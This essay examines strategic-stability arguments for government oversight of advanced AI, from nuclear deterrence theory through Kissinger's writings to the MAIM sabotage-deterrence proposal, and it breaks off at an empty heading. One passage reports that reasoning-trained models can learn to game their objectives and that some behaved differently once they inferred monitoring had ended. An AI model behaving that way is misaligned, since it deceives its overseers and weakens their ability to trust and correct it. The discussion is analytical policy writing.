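# Strategic-stability arguments for government oversight of advanced AI

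## What strategic stability means and why AI was brought into it

Strategic stability is a term from nuclear strategy. In its strict sense, it means that no nuclear power sees an advantage in striking first. American and Soviet planners developed the idea during the Cold War, and in the 2020s some statesmen, technologists and security scholars began to apply it to artificial intelligence. They argue that governments must oversee advanced AI because it could upset the balance that keeps nuclear powers from war, or weaken the judgement of the leaders who maintain that balance. Some opponents doubt the danger. Others accept it but don't trust governments to oversee AI, and would rather spread control of the technology widely.

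### One phrase, several meanings

Strategic stability has no single agreed definition. In Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), a volume of essays from the US Army War College, the nuclear-policy scholar James Acton lists three uses of the term. He takes the list from Edward Warner, who represented the US Secretary of Defense at the talks on New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. In the narrowest use, strategic stability means that no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up its nuclear force (arms-race stability). In a broader use, it means the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states. In the broadest, it means a region or world at peace.

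The narrow meaning rests on a mechanism that the economist Thomas Schelling described in 1960. Two states are in a severe crisis, and each has weapons that could destroy the other's weapons on the ground. The first state does not want a war, but it knows that whoever fires first will suffer less. It also knows that its rival can work this out and might fire out of fear, which gives the first state a reason to fire even sooner. Schelling called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", and it can lead to war even if neither side is aggressive. Acton defines crisis stability as the absence of this pressure, and adds that the pressure is only one of the ways a nuclear war could start. How easily a political crisis gets out of control depends partly on how vulnerable the weapons are.

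Acton treats arms racing as a slower response to the same fear. A government that worries about losing its weapons to a first strike can use them within minutes, raise their alert level within hours or days, move them over months, or build more of them over years. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike during the previous summer's Berlin crisis. This seems to have been part of why he sent missiles to Cuba, even though the United States had not attacked anyone. The same reasoning applies to AI, because a new technology can be destabilising long before it works, or even if it never works, so long as a rival's planners believe it will.

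The *Soviet-United States Joint Statement on Future Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Arms*, issued in June 1990, comes closest to an official definition of strategic stability. In it, the two governments agreed to seek agreements that would make forces more survivable, remove incentives for a first strike and put offensive and defensive weapons in "an appropriate relationship". Acton finds that Russian officials use the term more broadly, to cover NATO's conventional strength, and that Chinese scholars doubt whether it can apply between powers as unequal as China and the United States.

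Writers on AI inherited this confusion about what strategic stability means. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper against racing to build superintelligence, bases its definition on the 1990 statement. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), on the automation of nuclear forces, gives both a narrow and a broad definition. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), on safeguards built into AI hardware, uses the term for both the worry that AI might undermine nuclear deterrents and the separate worry that it might rapidly shift the general balance of power between states.

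Conflating the two worries is a mistake because they need different evidence. Proof that AI will never find a submarine at sea would largely answer the worry that AI could undermine nuclear deterrents. It would do little to answer the worry about shifts in power, since a state that sees itself falling hopelessly behind might still consider war while it has the chance. A country could also grow far richer and stronger through AI without anybody's deterrent failing, so establishing one claim does not establish the other.

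### Retaliation and the problem with shields

Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack, removes the temptation to strike first. When two states can each destroy the other even after being struck first, they are in a condition called mutual assured destruction, or MAD. This condition depends on their arsenals and can hold whether or not either government wants it.

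Having more weapons than an adversary does not by itself produce strategic stability. In 1951, the United States had 428 atomic weapons and the Soviet Union 25, by the count in Colby and Gerson's volume, yet American officials still feared a surprise attack. In 1957 the Gaither Committee, a government panel, concluded that deterrence depended on a retaliatory force that could survive an attack, and that the American force might not.

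Schelling's foreword to the volume describes how the United States made its nuclear forces harder to destroy in a first strike. The air force kept a fraction of its bombers in the air at all times. It replaced the Atlas and Titan missiles, which could take longer to fuel than a Soviet missile took to arrive, with quick-launching Minuteman missiles in scattered, hardened silos. The navy put Polaris missiles in submarines that planners believed no one could detect. Strategists call the combination of bombers, land missiles and submarines the triad. It is valuable because an attacker has to catch the aircraft before they take off, hit every silo accurately and find every submarine, all at once. Finding submarines comes up most in arguments about AI, because a submarine is safe only while it is hidden, which depends on the other side failing to make sense of faint signals.

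This reasoning led Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense in the 1960s, to tell the Senate he was pleased that the Soviets were building retaliatory forces that could survive an American attack. When some senators asked why he did not prefer a vulnerable enemy, he answered that the Soviets could not consider attacking unless they thought their own forces were vulnerable.

Missile defence is the other odd case. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads, and one builds a shield that can stop 100. The shield is nearly useless against a full attack, because 900 warheads get through. But if its owner strikes first and destroys 900 warheads on the ground, the shield can stop the 100 that the other side can fire back. The shield is therefore most useful to its owner in a first strike, which gives the other side reason to build more missiles or to fire early.

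Soviet leaders at first disagreed. The PIR Center (2024), a Russian research institute, sums up their view as "Defense is moral and offense is immoral", and they had already begun building a defensive system around Moscow. They eventually accepted the American argument, and in 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to a small amount of missile defence. The United States announced its withdrawal in 2001. In January 2025 President Trump announced a large expansion of air and missile defences called "Golden Dome", according to a paper on AI and nuclear risk from Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

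Some strategists have never accepted stability as the right goal. Acton describes an American school which holds that adversaries behave better when they fear a disarming strike, and that this benefit outweighs the extra pressure on them to shoot first. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* reports that Schelling himself was working out how to use nuclear weapons for coercion in the same years he was working out how to make deterrence stable. A planner from the school Acton describes would count an AI system that could find Russian submarines as a gain for the United States, which is one reason an appeal to stability does not persuade everyone.

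### The AI terms, and two routes to instability

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. At the end of 2026, the leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The same model can write code, summarise intelligence reports and draft a tenancy agreement. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that, because AI has such varied uses, scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, though they agree that it could include one in military applications.

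A trained model consists largely of a long list of numbers called weights. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and sell access to the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model, alter it or train away its safeguards, and no one can recall the copies.

Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) distinguishes it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent people at most such tasks. The paper also takes seriously the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. The speed of the transition matters to strategists as much as the level of capability reached, because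 a fast transition might leave a single state with a decisive lead, while a slow one gives rivals time to adapt.

AI could disturb stability by changing the military balance, or what states believe about it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that AI-based intelligence work may make it much easier to locate warheads, missiles and submarines. Nuclear powers that feared this would move towards hair-trigger alert and start taking ambiguous warning signs seriously. Rendall and colleagues also mention leak-proof missile defence, a stronger form of the old concern about missile shields. They observe that inspectors cannot count AI capability the way they count missiles, so two governments might each enter a war believing that they would win it.

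AI could also affect how people make decisions. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), an editorial by the American group's director, Daryl Kimball, argues that AI will leave less time for human judgement and may give commanders a machine-generated list of options that omits the creative ones. Kimball also points to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own. Perry World House goes further, arguing that AI's military consequences depend more on organisations' training, doctrine and routines than on what any one model can do. This view also weakens some of the case for alarm about the military balance, because armed forces integrate new tools slowly.

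### The argument for oversight, step by step

Individual authors differ a good deal, but the general form of the case is this:

1. Advanced AI changes the balance between nuclear powers, or the way their leaders decide.
2. The private companies that develop it do not bear the cost of a resulting war or near-war, so they will spend too little on preventing one.
3. Only states can manage the danger, because only states command armed forces, make treaties and can compel companies.
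4. States must therefore oversee AI.

Oversight here means any legal power to inspect, test, license, restrict or halt the development or release of AI, up to and including state ownership.

A reader can reject any one of these steps and still accept the others. The political scientist James Fearon disputes the first, arguing that countermeasures would protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent adversary. Rendall and colleagues reply that groundless fears of a first strike could still make states quick to launch their weapons. This reply is fair, but it changes the problem, because the remedy for groundless fears may be reassurance between governments and have little to do with AI companies.

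The second step looks weakest when applied to decisions in a crisis. By Kimball's account, the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to put AI into nuclear command and control, so the state is both the customer and a source of the hazard. He proposes binding governments to a formal commitment to human control over any use of nuclear weapons, and to technical "firebreaks" that block AI-enabled actions that would lead to nuclear escalation. The step is stronger for frontier development in general, where a company collects the profit from moving fast and the whole world shares the risk. Even there, someone might think that liability law and nervous customers make companies careful enough.

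On the third step, states may be the only bodies with the authority to manage the danger and still be unable to do it. A treaty needs willing partners, and a licence is of little use once a model's weights are on thousands of private machines. The fourth step can fail even if the other three are sound, because a government in control of advanced AI could use it against its own citizens, and that might be the worse danger. The premises also don't establish how much oversight is justified, since a right to inspect and outright nationalisation are both consistent with the conclusion.

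Four positions have formed around this outline. Henry Kissinger and his co-authors argue from statecraft and give great weight to the judgement of leaders. Proponents of deterrence expect rival states to hold one another back by threatening to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. Advocates of restraint see the race itself as the main danger and want governments to slow it. Supporters of broad access reject the conclusion because they think concentrating advanced AI under a few authorities is riskier than letting it spread.

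### Nuclear arms control in 2026

All this has come as nuclear arms control has weakened. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers each, expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor (NTD, *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires*, 2026). Its expiry left the two largest arsenals without a cap for the first time in more than half a century (Associated Press, *The last US-Russia nuclear pact expires*, 2026).

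President Putin had offered to keep respecting the treaty's central limits informally for a year. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reports that Trump first called this a "good idea" and that Washington never formally answered. Days after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister said Moscow would keep to the limits as long as the United States did, so the end of the treaty did not mean an immediate build-up. American officials want any new agreement to address China's growing arsenal. China refuses to join disarmament talks at this stage and says the two larger powers must cut first.

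In May 2026, the five-yearly review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, ended without a consensus document for the third time in a row. The next conference is due in 2031. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) attributes the failure largely to a dispute between the United States and Iran over a sentence about Iran's nuclear ambitions. AI did not cause the failure, but negotiators also dropped a reference directly relevant to AI. The first draft had mentioned maintaining human control over nuclear weapons, and the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that this was gone by the fourth revision.

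Trump, Putin and China's President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026); Trump also said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. The Arms Control Association was unimpressed, noting in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the same three countries, with Britain and France, have held a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

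Perry World House is more hopeful, and thinks agreement may be easier to reach on the narrow overlap between AI and nuclear weapons than on either subject alone. It argues that because militaries adopt AI slowly, a deal reached now would govern capabilities that will still be changing for years. It also expects commercial testing standards, which are already partly public, to be easier to write into an agreement than standards from a classified programme. The loss of the human-control language in New York is evidence against that hope, since a general statement of principle should have been one of the easier things to agree on.

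## The case from statecraft: Kissinger, Allison, Schmidt and Mundie

Henry Kissinger, national security adviser and Secretary of State under Presidents Nixon and Ford, was the best known of the statesmen who applied nuclear thinking to AI. His interest began around 2015, when he was in his nineties. He was about to skip a conference session on AI when he heard the speaker describe a program that had taught itself the board game Go. He later wrote about how such machines might affect politics, with several co-authors: Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist and dean at MIT; Craig Mundie, a former chief research and strategy officer at Microsoft; and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist who had worked in the Pentagon.

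Kissinger's first essay on AI, *How the Enlightenment Ends* (The Atlantic, 2018), is about human thought and barely mentions war. He, Schmidt and Huttenlocher made the link to nuclear strategy in *The Metamorphosis* (The Atlantic, 2019). They argued that arms control had depended on each side disclosing what it had, but that a weapon or tactic devised in secret by an AI system is most useful while the rival doesn't know about it, so neither government will want to reveal it in negotiations. They developed the argument in a book, *The Age of AI* (2021). In October 2023, weeks before Kissinger died, he and Allison turned it into a programme for governments. His last book, *Genesis*, written with Schmidt and Mundie, appeared in November 2024.

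Reviewers who knew the field had reservations about these books. Glenn (2023), reviewing *The Age of AI* for the US Army War College, found little that would be new to readers versed in the subject, but thought its implications for national security deserved attention. A LessWrong review of *Genesis* calls the book "frustratingly abstract and vague" and describes its picture of AI as several years out of date. The reviewer nevertheless expects Kissinger's reputation to make some political and military leaders take the risks more seriously, which is a fair explanation of why these writings matter.

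### Conclusions without reasons

Kissinger's 2018 essay describes three dangers. First, an AI system may misinterpret its instructions. The chatbot Tay, for example, was meant to talk like a friendly 19-year-old but became racist. Second, people may adapt their thinking to the machine. Third, the machine may achieve what people wanted but be unable to explain why its answer is right.

Better engineering can in principle deal with misread instructions, but a machine's inability to explain its results would remain a problem even if it were never wrong. Kissinger and Schmidt discussed an example in December 2021, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology*. Researchers at MIT had used AI to search 100 million compounds for a new kind of antibiotic and had found one, halicin, that appeared to work well. Schmidt offered this as good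 news, but Kissinger interrupted to point out that the scientists knew the drug worked but did not know why.

This may not matter much for a drug, since researchers can test it on infected animals and then on patients. A president whose system recommends putting the bomber force on alert can't run such a test. The crisis happens once, the rival reacts to whatever the president does, and nobody learns what the other choice would have led to. Because the president can't check the result beforehand, they can only check the system's reasons. Without those reasons, they must either hand the decision to the system or overrule it without knowing what they are overruling.

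In The Wall Street Journal's *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution* (2023), Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher warn of mass obedience to an authority whose reasoning people cannot access, and compare it to the hold of twentieth-century ideologies. They add that some problems would remain even if models became fully accurate and interpretable. People who think less for themselves get worse at it, and future leaders might learn negotiation and military strategy largely from machines. Kissinger told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that his deepest concern was the temptation to let AI do the "conceptual final thinking". *Genesis*, as quoted in Publishers Weekly's *Genesis* (2024), raises the prospect of a return to "premodern acceptance of unexplained authority".

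*Genesis* also compares humanity to the Aztecs. According to Michigan Public's *6 unsettling thoughts Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence* (2025), the book describes how their emperor met the Spanish newcomers, took their advice and then became their hostage. The parallel is loose because the Spaniards had aims of their own, and the authors never settled whether AI does. Kissinger wrote in 2018 that AI "establishes its own objectives", but in 2019 he and his co-authors wrote that it has no independently developed intent or goals.

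Leaders have always acted on advice they could not fully check. A president cannot redo an intelligence agency's work, but can ask an analyst where a claim came from, get a second agency's view, and fire people who turn out to be wrong. Some of these checks carry over to AI, since a government can put the same question to several different models. The danger therefore depends a good deal on whether officials keep questioning the advice they get, which researchers could test through experiments on AI advice in crises.

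Taken literally, the claim that AI cannot explain itself is also out of date. It fitted the game-playing systems of 2018, but current models write out their reasoning at length. Schmidt took account of this in *Why Kissinger Worried About AI* (2025), an article for TIME. He notes that training models to reason step by step can also teach them to game their objectives, and that researchers have caught some models behaving differently when they infer that monitoring has ended. If so, a leader may now receive plenty of reasons and still not know whether those reasons produced the answer. This claim is narrower than Kissinger's and easier to defend.

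NDU Press (2018) published a fictional scenario that shows what the problem might look like after a war. American and Chinese officials each say their own side was only reacting. In private, both governments try to work out why their AI strategists acted as they did. The builders reply that their customers' hurry left them no time to keep the explanation tools up to date.

These arguments mainly imply a rule for governments' own conduct. *The Age of AI*, as quoted in Gardels's *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, recommends that human beings bear final responsibility for using advanced weapons and that rivals agree on ways to lengthen the time for decision in a crisis. Human approval achieves little if the person giving it can't examine the AI's recommendation, so the extra time matters more than the formal veto. Neither measure requires licensing AI companies. The case for overseeing companies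 comes from the 2023 article.

### Three differences from nuclear weapons

Kissinger and Allison (2023) begin *The Path to AI Arms Control* with the record since 1945. Great powers have not fought a war with each other, no state has used nuclear weapons again, and only nine states have them. They think the lessons of that period are the best guidance available on AI, if leaders understand three ways in which AI is different.

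Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI. Kissinger and Allison say the companies are locked in a "gladiatorial struggle" and conclude that "national interests are certain to be underweighted" when the companies trade risk against reward. Someone outside the contest therefore has to set limits, but that doesn't show that a government would weigh the risks better. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie partly conceded this a year later in *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They write that governments promote their national AI firms abroad while claiming to stand up for citizens who distrust those firms, and they suspect that governments cannot keep doing both.

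AI is also digital, so nobody can count it the way the superpowers counted each other's missiles, and nuclear limits emerged where counting was possible. This difficulty supports a government role in two ways, even though it may seem to make control hopeless.

If no government can tell how far a rival has got with advanced AI, each will assume the worst. The 2024 article calls this a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe and respond in kind. It predicts that companies and countries will stop publishing research, or even publish misleading results, and that governments will put speed and secrecy ahead of safety. It gives the example of the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who worked out in 1942 that the United States was building an atomic bomb because American and British scientists had suddenly stopped publishing on fission. Their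 silence revealed the project and gave a rival reason to hurry. Only governments can reassure each other about such projects.

There is also a practical reason to involve governments. Satellites could photograph missile silos, but an inspector who wants to know what an AI model can do has to get inside the company or the data centre, and the state with jurisdiction there is the one that can order access. Kissinger and Allison don't say this explicitly, but their proposals rely on it.

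Finally, AI develops faster than diplomats can negotiate. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty came 27 years after. Kissinger and Allison want restraints in place before states build AI into their security systems and before machines start to set their own objectives, which some experts in 2023 expected within five years. They therefore put national action first, since a government can regulate its own companies without waiting for a rival to sign a treaty.

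Speed is a problem for domestic rules too. They cite as a model the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt led and which reported in 2021. Schmidt told the Council on Foreign Relations that by that December the annual defence bill included about half of the commission's recommendations, and that the country was "getting there too slowly". That is a good result for a commission, but AI companies can release several generations of models while a legislature considers the other half.

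### Why the authors reject a pause, a ban and a world authority

By the time of the 2023 article, Elon Musk had called for a six-month pause in AI development, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for abolishing AI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus for a global body to control it. Kissinger and Allison reject all three proposals because each would require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. No great power, they write, has ever forgone a new technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival.

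Their main evidence is from 1946. Henry Stimson, who had been Secretary of War, wanted the United States to share control of the bomb with the Soviet Union and Britain. A committee under Dean Acheson developed this into a plan for a United Nations authority that alone would own atomic weapons. Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the UN, and the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, rejected it outright. Even Britain and France, which had American protection, later built their own bombs.

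This is good evidence against a world authority, since Marcus's proposal resembles the Baruch Plan fairly closely. It is much weaker evidence against a six-month pause, which a government could impose on its own companies and lift without handing power to anyone. The claim that no great power has ever held back is also too sweeping, because Kissinger and Allison themselves cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which two rivals held back.

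The story of the Baruch Plan has other readings. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports that Boudreaux and colleagues concluded Moscow refused because the plan seemed to lock in American dominance. If they are right, a fairer plan might have had a better chance. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose study the review also covers, found that between 1944 and 1951 great powers seriously discussed proposals that would normally look naive. Such periods are short, so a statesman might want to have a radical plan ready for one.

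Kissinger, Allison, Schmidt and Mundie have a less settled position than the 2023 article suggests. *Genesis* expresses a preference that no AI surpassing human intellect emerge unless it is properly aligned with human values, according to The Washington Times (2024). Schmidt went further at a Harvard event with Allison that November. According to Russia Matters, in *AI in the Context of Great Power Competition* (2024), he described a boundary beyond which people don't know what the systems are doing, and said "we should stop" there. That rule would require a pause once AI reached the boundary. Somebody would need the power to enforce it in both the United States and China, and that difficulty led Kissinger and Allison to dismiss a pause.

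### What they want governments to do

Kissinger and Allison propose a US national commission of nonpartisan former leaders from business, Congress, the armed forces and the intelligence services. The commission would recommend mandatory safeguards. Kissinger and Allison suggest that these include continuous assessment of the large-scale computing needed to train the biggest models, and stress tests for extreme risks before a company releases a new model. They also want every company that trains or develops such models to set up a group to study their human and geopolitical effects.

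Internationally, they urged President Biden and President Xi to meet privately around the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco in November 2023. Each would explain how he judged the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it was stopping its companies from exporting those risks. A group of American and Chinese scientists and other advisers would then prepare further talks, modeled on "Track II" diplomacy, in which private individuals meet without their governments' formal endorsement. Formal negotiations among the countries with advanced AI would follow, leading to an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites.

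Kissinger and Allison do not explain how that agency would differ from the global body they had just rejected. Presumably the difference is that the IAEA inspects things that states own, whereas the authority proposed in 1946 would have owned the weapons itself. *The Age of AI* had proposed something harsher, a nonproliferation effort by the major AI powers "backed by diplomacy and the threat of force" against anyone acquiring the technology for unacceptably destructive purposes. So Kissinger and his co-authors think great powers won't accept limits from above, but they are willing to let those powers impose limits on everyone else. The nuclear order is similarly unequal, and states denied nuclear weapons have long resented it.

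In *Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit*, a review of *Genesis*, Coleman (2025) reports that Kissinger hoped for a rules-based order like the one that grew out of the nuclear treaties, while his co-authors Schmidt and Mundie warned that the pace of AI would make such agreements hard to carry out.

This is a moderate programme of oversight. The 2023 article leaves open who would judge the stress tests and what would happen to a model that failed. Without a power to block release, the tests would only provide information. The authors also do not want the state to run the industry. Allison, in *The National Insecurity of AI* (2024), calls nationalising the leading companies "sheer fantasy" in the United States, because Americans have little confidence in their government and politicians depend on money from wealthy people and companies. Schmidt said in 2021 that he had ridiculed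 the European Union's draft AI rules as strict enough to kill the industry there.

Schmidt and Mundie have a stake in the outcome. Schmidt disclosed in his TIME article that he is an investor in Anthropic, and CSIS's *Book Launch* (2024), an event notice from a Washington think tank, describes Mundie as an adviser to OpenAI. Rules that require testing but never a halt would suit both companies well enough. These ties are a reason to scrutinize the case against a pause, but they don't refute it.

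### How far the nuclear analogy holds

Critics usually begin with the kind of technology AI is. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) argues that AI is closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to any particular weapon. Governments can agree to cap warheads because warheads have one purpose and civilian services such as hospitals don't depend on them. A cap on AI capability would limit its use in medicine and accounting as well as in war, so it would mean giving up far more and would meet far more resistance. Kissinger and Allison do not include this difference among their three, though it may be the most important.

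The review of the nuclear analogy also collects more specific objections from opponents of an "IAEA for AI". They argue that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules, even with physical material to inspect, and that software is harder to track than physical material and changes faster than institutions do. AI also has had no equivalent of Hiroshima, which made the danger of nuclear weapons clear to governments. Schmidt similarly observed in 2021 that Kissinger's generation had worked out its doctrines after a tragedy, and said he would like the conversation about AI to come before one.

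The usual reply is to treat advanced chips as the counterpart of uranium, since they are physical and few companies can make them. Baker argues that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying a nuclear one if inspectors focused on hardware and governments prepared the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues also favour controls on chips, but they point out that chips give off no radiation to detect, and that a trained model's weights can spread in a way that has no direct nuclear parallel.

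The review's author, Sophia Hatz, defends the analogy on other grounds. She argues that nuclear history provides a language for describing strategic competition, shows what is unlikely to work, and makes bold proposals respectable, even if the two technologies are not much alike. That is reasonable, but her sample favours the conclusion because she included only works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. This excludes most people who think doing so is a waste of time.

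Kissinger and Allison concede that the differences between AI and nuclear weapons are "at least as significant as the ...", and a year later Allison called them "more salient". He still draws a modest and fairly convincing lesson from the nuclear case, that deadly rivals can find interests in common. When the United States invented electronic locks that stopped anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without the president's authorisation, it had good reason to want the Soviet Union to have them too.

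The long peace is much weaker evidence that the old methods would work again. It is a single case, and Allison credits it partly to "grace and good fortune". He recalls that Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. With odds that high, either good policy or luck could explain why war was avoided.

Since 2023 the plan has also lost one of the conditions it relied on. Kissinger and Allison saw a brief opportunity for agreement because only the United States and China could train the most sophisticated models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model with open weights. Schmidt wrote that November that no mechanism exists to manage the spread of AI the way export limits on enriched uranium and plutonium once managed the spread of nuclear weapons. The American and Chinese presidents could still agree on what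 their companies may build next, but they could not recall models those companies have already released with open weights.

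## The case from deterrence: Superintelligence Strategy and its critics

In March 2025, four months after *Genesis* appeared, Eric Schmidt co-wrote a plan that could begin without any agreement between presidents. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rival states will keep one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Researchers at several institutes soon published objections, and Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied in September.

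### Three threats and three rejected strategies

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang begin with three threats. A rival state could gain sole control of superintelligence and invent weapons faster than anyone else could counter them, perhaps including some that defeat nuclear retaliation. Rogue actors such as terrorists could use capable AI to design a pathogen or attack critical infrastructure. And developers could lose control of the system.

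The greatest concern in *Superintelligence Strategy* is "intelligence recursion", its term for AI systems doing AI research without human involvement. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, distinguish this from research in which AI only assists people. A developer that ran thousands of such systems at once might make years of progress in months, while understanding less and less of what it was building. Recursion is therefore a likely route to both dominance and disaster, and the case for MAIM depends on its being both.

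*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects three existing strategies. Under a hands-off policy, companies could build and release what they liked, and terrorists would get the same models as everyone else. A voluntary moratorium would prevent loss of control if everyone kept to it, but no government could check that its rivals had stopped. Under a state monopoly, one government would gather chips and scientists into a secret programme like the Manhattan Project. A programme that large would be hard to hide from rivals, and Hendrycks and his co-authors expect them to attack it before it finished.

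Kissinger and Allison had also rejected a pause, arguing that no great power gives up a technology its rival might use. MAIM starts from the same observation but ends up close to a pause, since each state would avoid the most dangerous research for fear of attack. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out the resemblance to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal that the signatories of a moratorium "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang keep the enforcement but do without the treaty, at least to begin with.

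### What the plan asks of governments

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes pursuing deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness together. Deterrence gives governments the most to do. Intelligence agencies would watch foreign AI projects, and military cyber units would prepare to disrupt them. Diplomats would tell rivals which activities would bring a response. New data centres would be built far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill few people. Eventually rivals would inspect one another's sites, possibly using AI inspectors to keep the owners' secrets private.

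Nonproliferation is aimed at rogue actors and draws on the controls on uranium. Governments would license exports of advanced chips and track where the chips go. Companies would build in safeguards against misuse and guard the weights of their most capable models, which rules out releasing those models openly. Competitiveness means growing stronger through AI without racing for dominance. Its main measure is making advanced chips at home, because most of them come from Taiwan, which China claims.

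Deterrence and nonproliferation are hard to combine because nonproliferation requires security good enough to keep criminals from stealing a model, while deterrence requires that a rival's spies can still see what the developer is doing. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, suggests that a government that wanted MAIM to work could deliberately stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity.

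If MAIM holds, a research decision inside a private company could bring an attack on the country where the company operates. That country's government would need to know what the company was doing and be able to stop it. This is a stronger argument for oversight than Kissinger and Allison's complaint that companies give too little weight to the national interest. It applies even to a company with excellent judgement, because a rival deciding whether to attack cannot know that the company's judgement is good.

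### How the threat of sabotage would work

If an American company were about to begin an intelligence recursion, China would have reason to stop it whether the company was likelier to succeed or to lose control. Success might allow the United States to dominate China, and a system outside the company's control would also threaten China. An American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would offer little reassurance, since nothing could hold the United States to it afterwards.

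China would therefore threaten to sabotage the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe possible responses that escalate from espionage and covert interference, through open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres, to threats against targets unrelated to AI. The milder responses give the other side a chance to back down. American leaders, expecting the project to fail and perhaps to start a war, would hold the company back or negotiate. The United States would have the same reasons to threaten a Chinese project.

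The argument depends on a large gap opening between the United States and China. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that it would. They estimate that China was only about six months behind in 2025, and they think it could probably steal an American model. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that six months could become an enormous lead once AI was doing the research. That is possible, but the whole case for sabotage then depends on a forecast of how fast automated research would go.

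### MAIM and MAD compared

The name invites a comparison with mutual assured destruction, and the two differ on nearly every point.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off the response | A nuclear attack | An AI project that seems close to giving a rival dominance |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the response does | Destroys the attacker's society | Delays or disables the project, with wider attacks in reserve |
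| What must stay vulnerable | Each side's population | Each side's AI projects |
| What must survive | Enough weapons to retaliate | Nothing in particular, since the threatening state acts first |
| Warning | Satellites and radar detect missiles | Spies, and perhaps inspectors, estimate what a project can do |
| Need to identify the attacker | Essential | Unnecessary for the sabotage to work |
| Chance of success | Close to certain | Unknown |
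| Risk of losing control of the technology | Low | Serious, and a further reason to attack |
| Shared understanding | Decades of doctrine and talks | Little so far |

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made MAD work and find each one missing or doubtful in MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test, because MAIM works by stopping a project in advance and so needs neither a force that can survive a first strike nor proof of who carried out an attack. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and say the parallel with MAD was mainly a teaching device.

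The reply answers the point about surviving forces but deals less well with attribution, because a country that cannot tell who sabotaged its data centre may hit back at the wrong state. The Iranian example is also a poor guide to a contest between the United States and China, since Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

Giving up the parallel with nuclear deterrence also creates a problem for MAIM. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first. MAIM requires first strikes to work, so it relies mainly on the pressure that crisis stability is meant to remove, although its targets are computers. Hendrycks and Khoja present MAIM as an arrangement for some years, until states can build something easier to verify.

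### False alarms: an illustrative example

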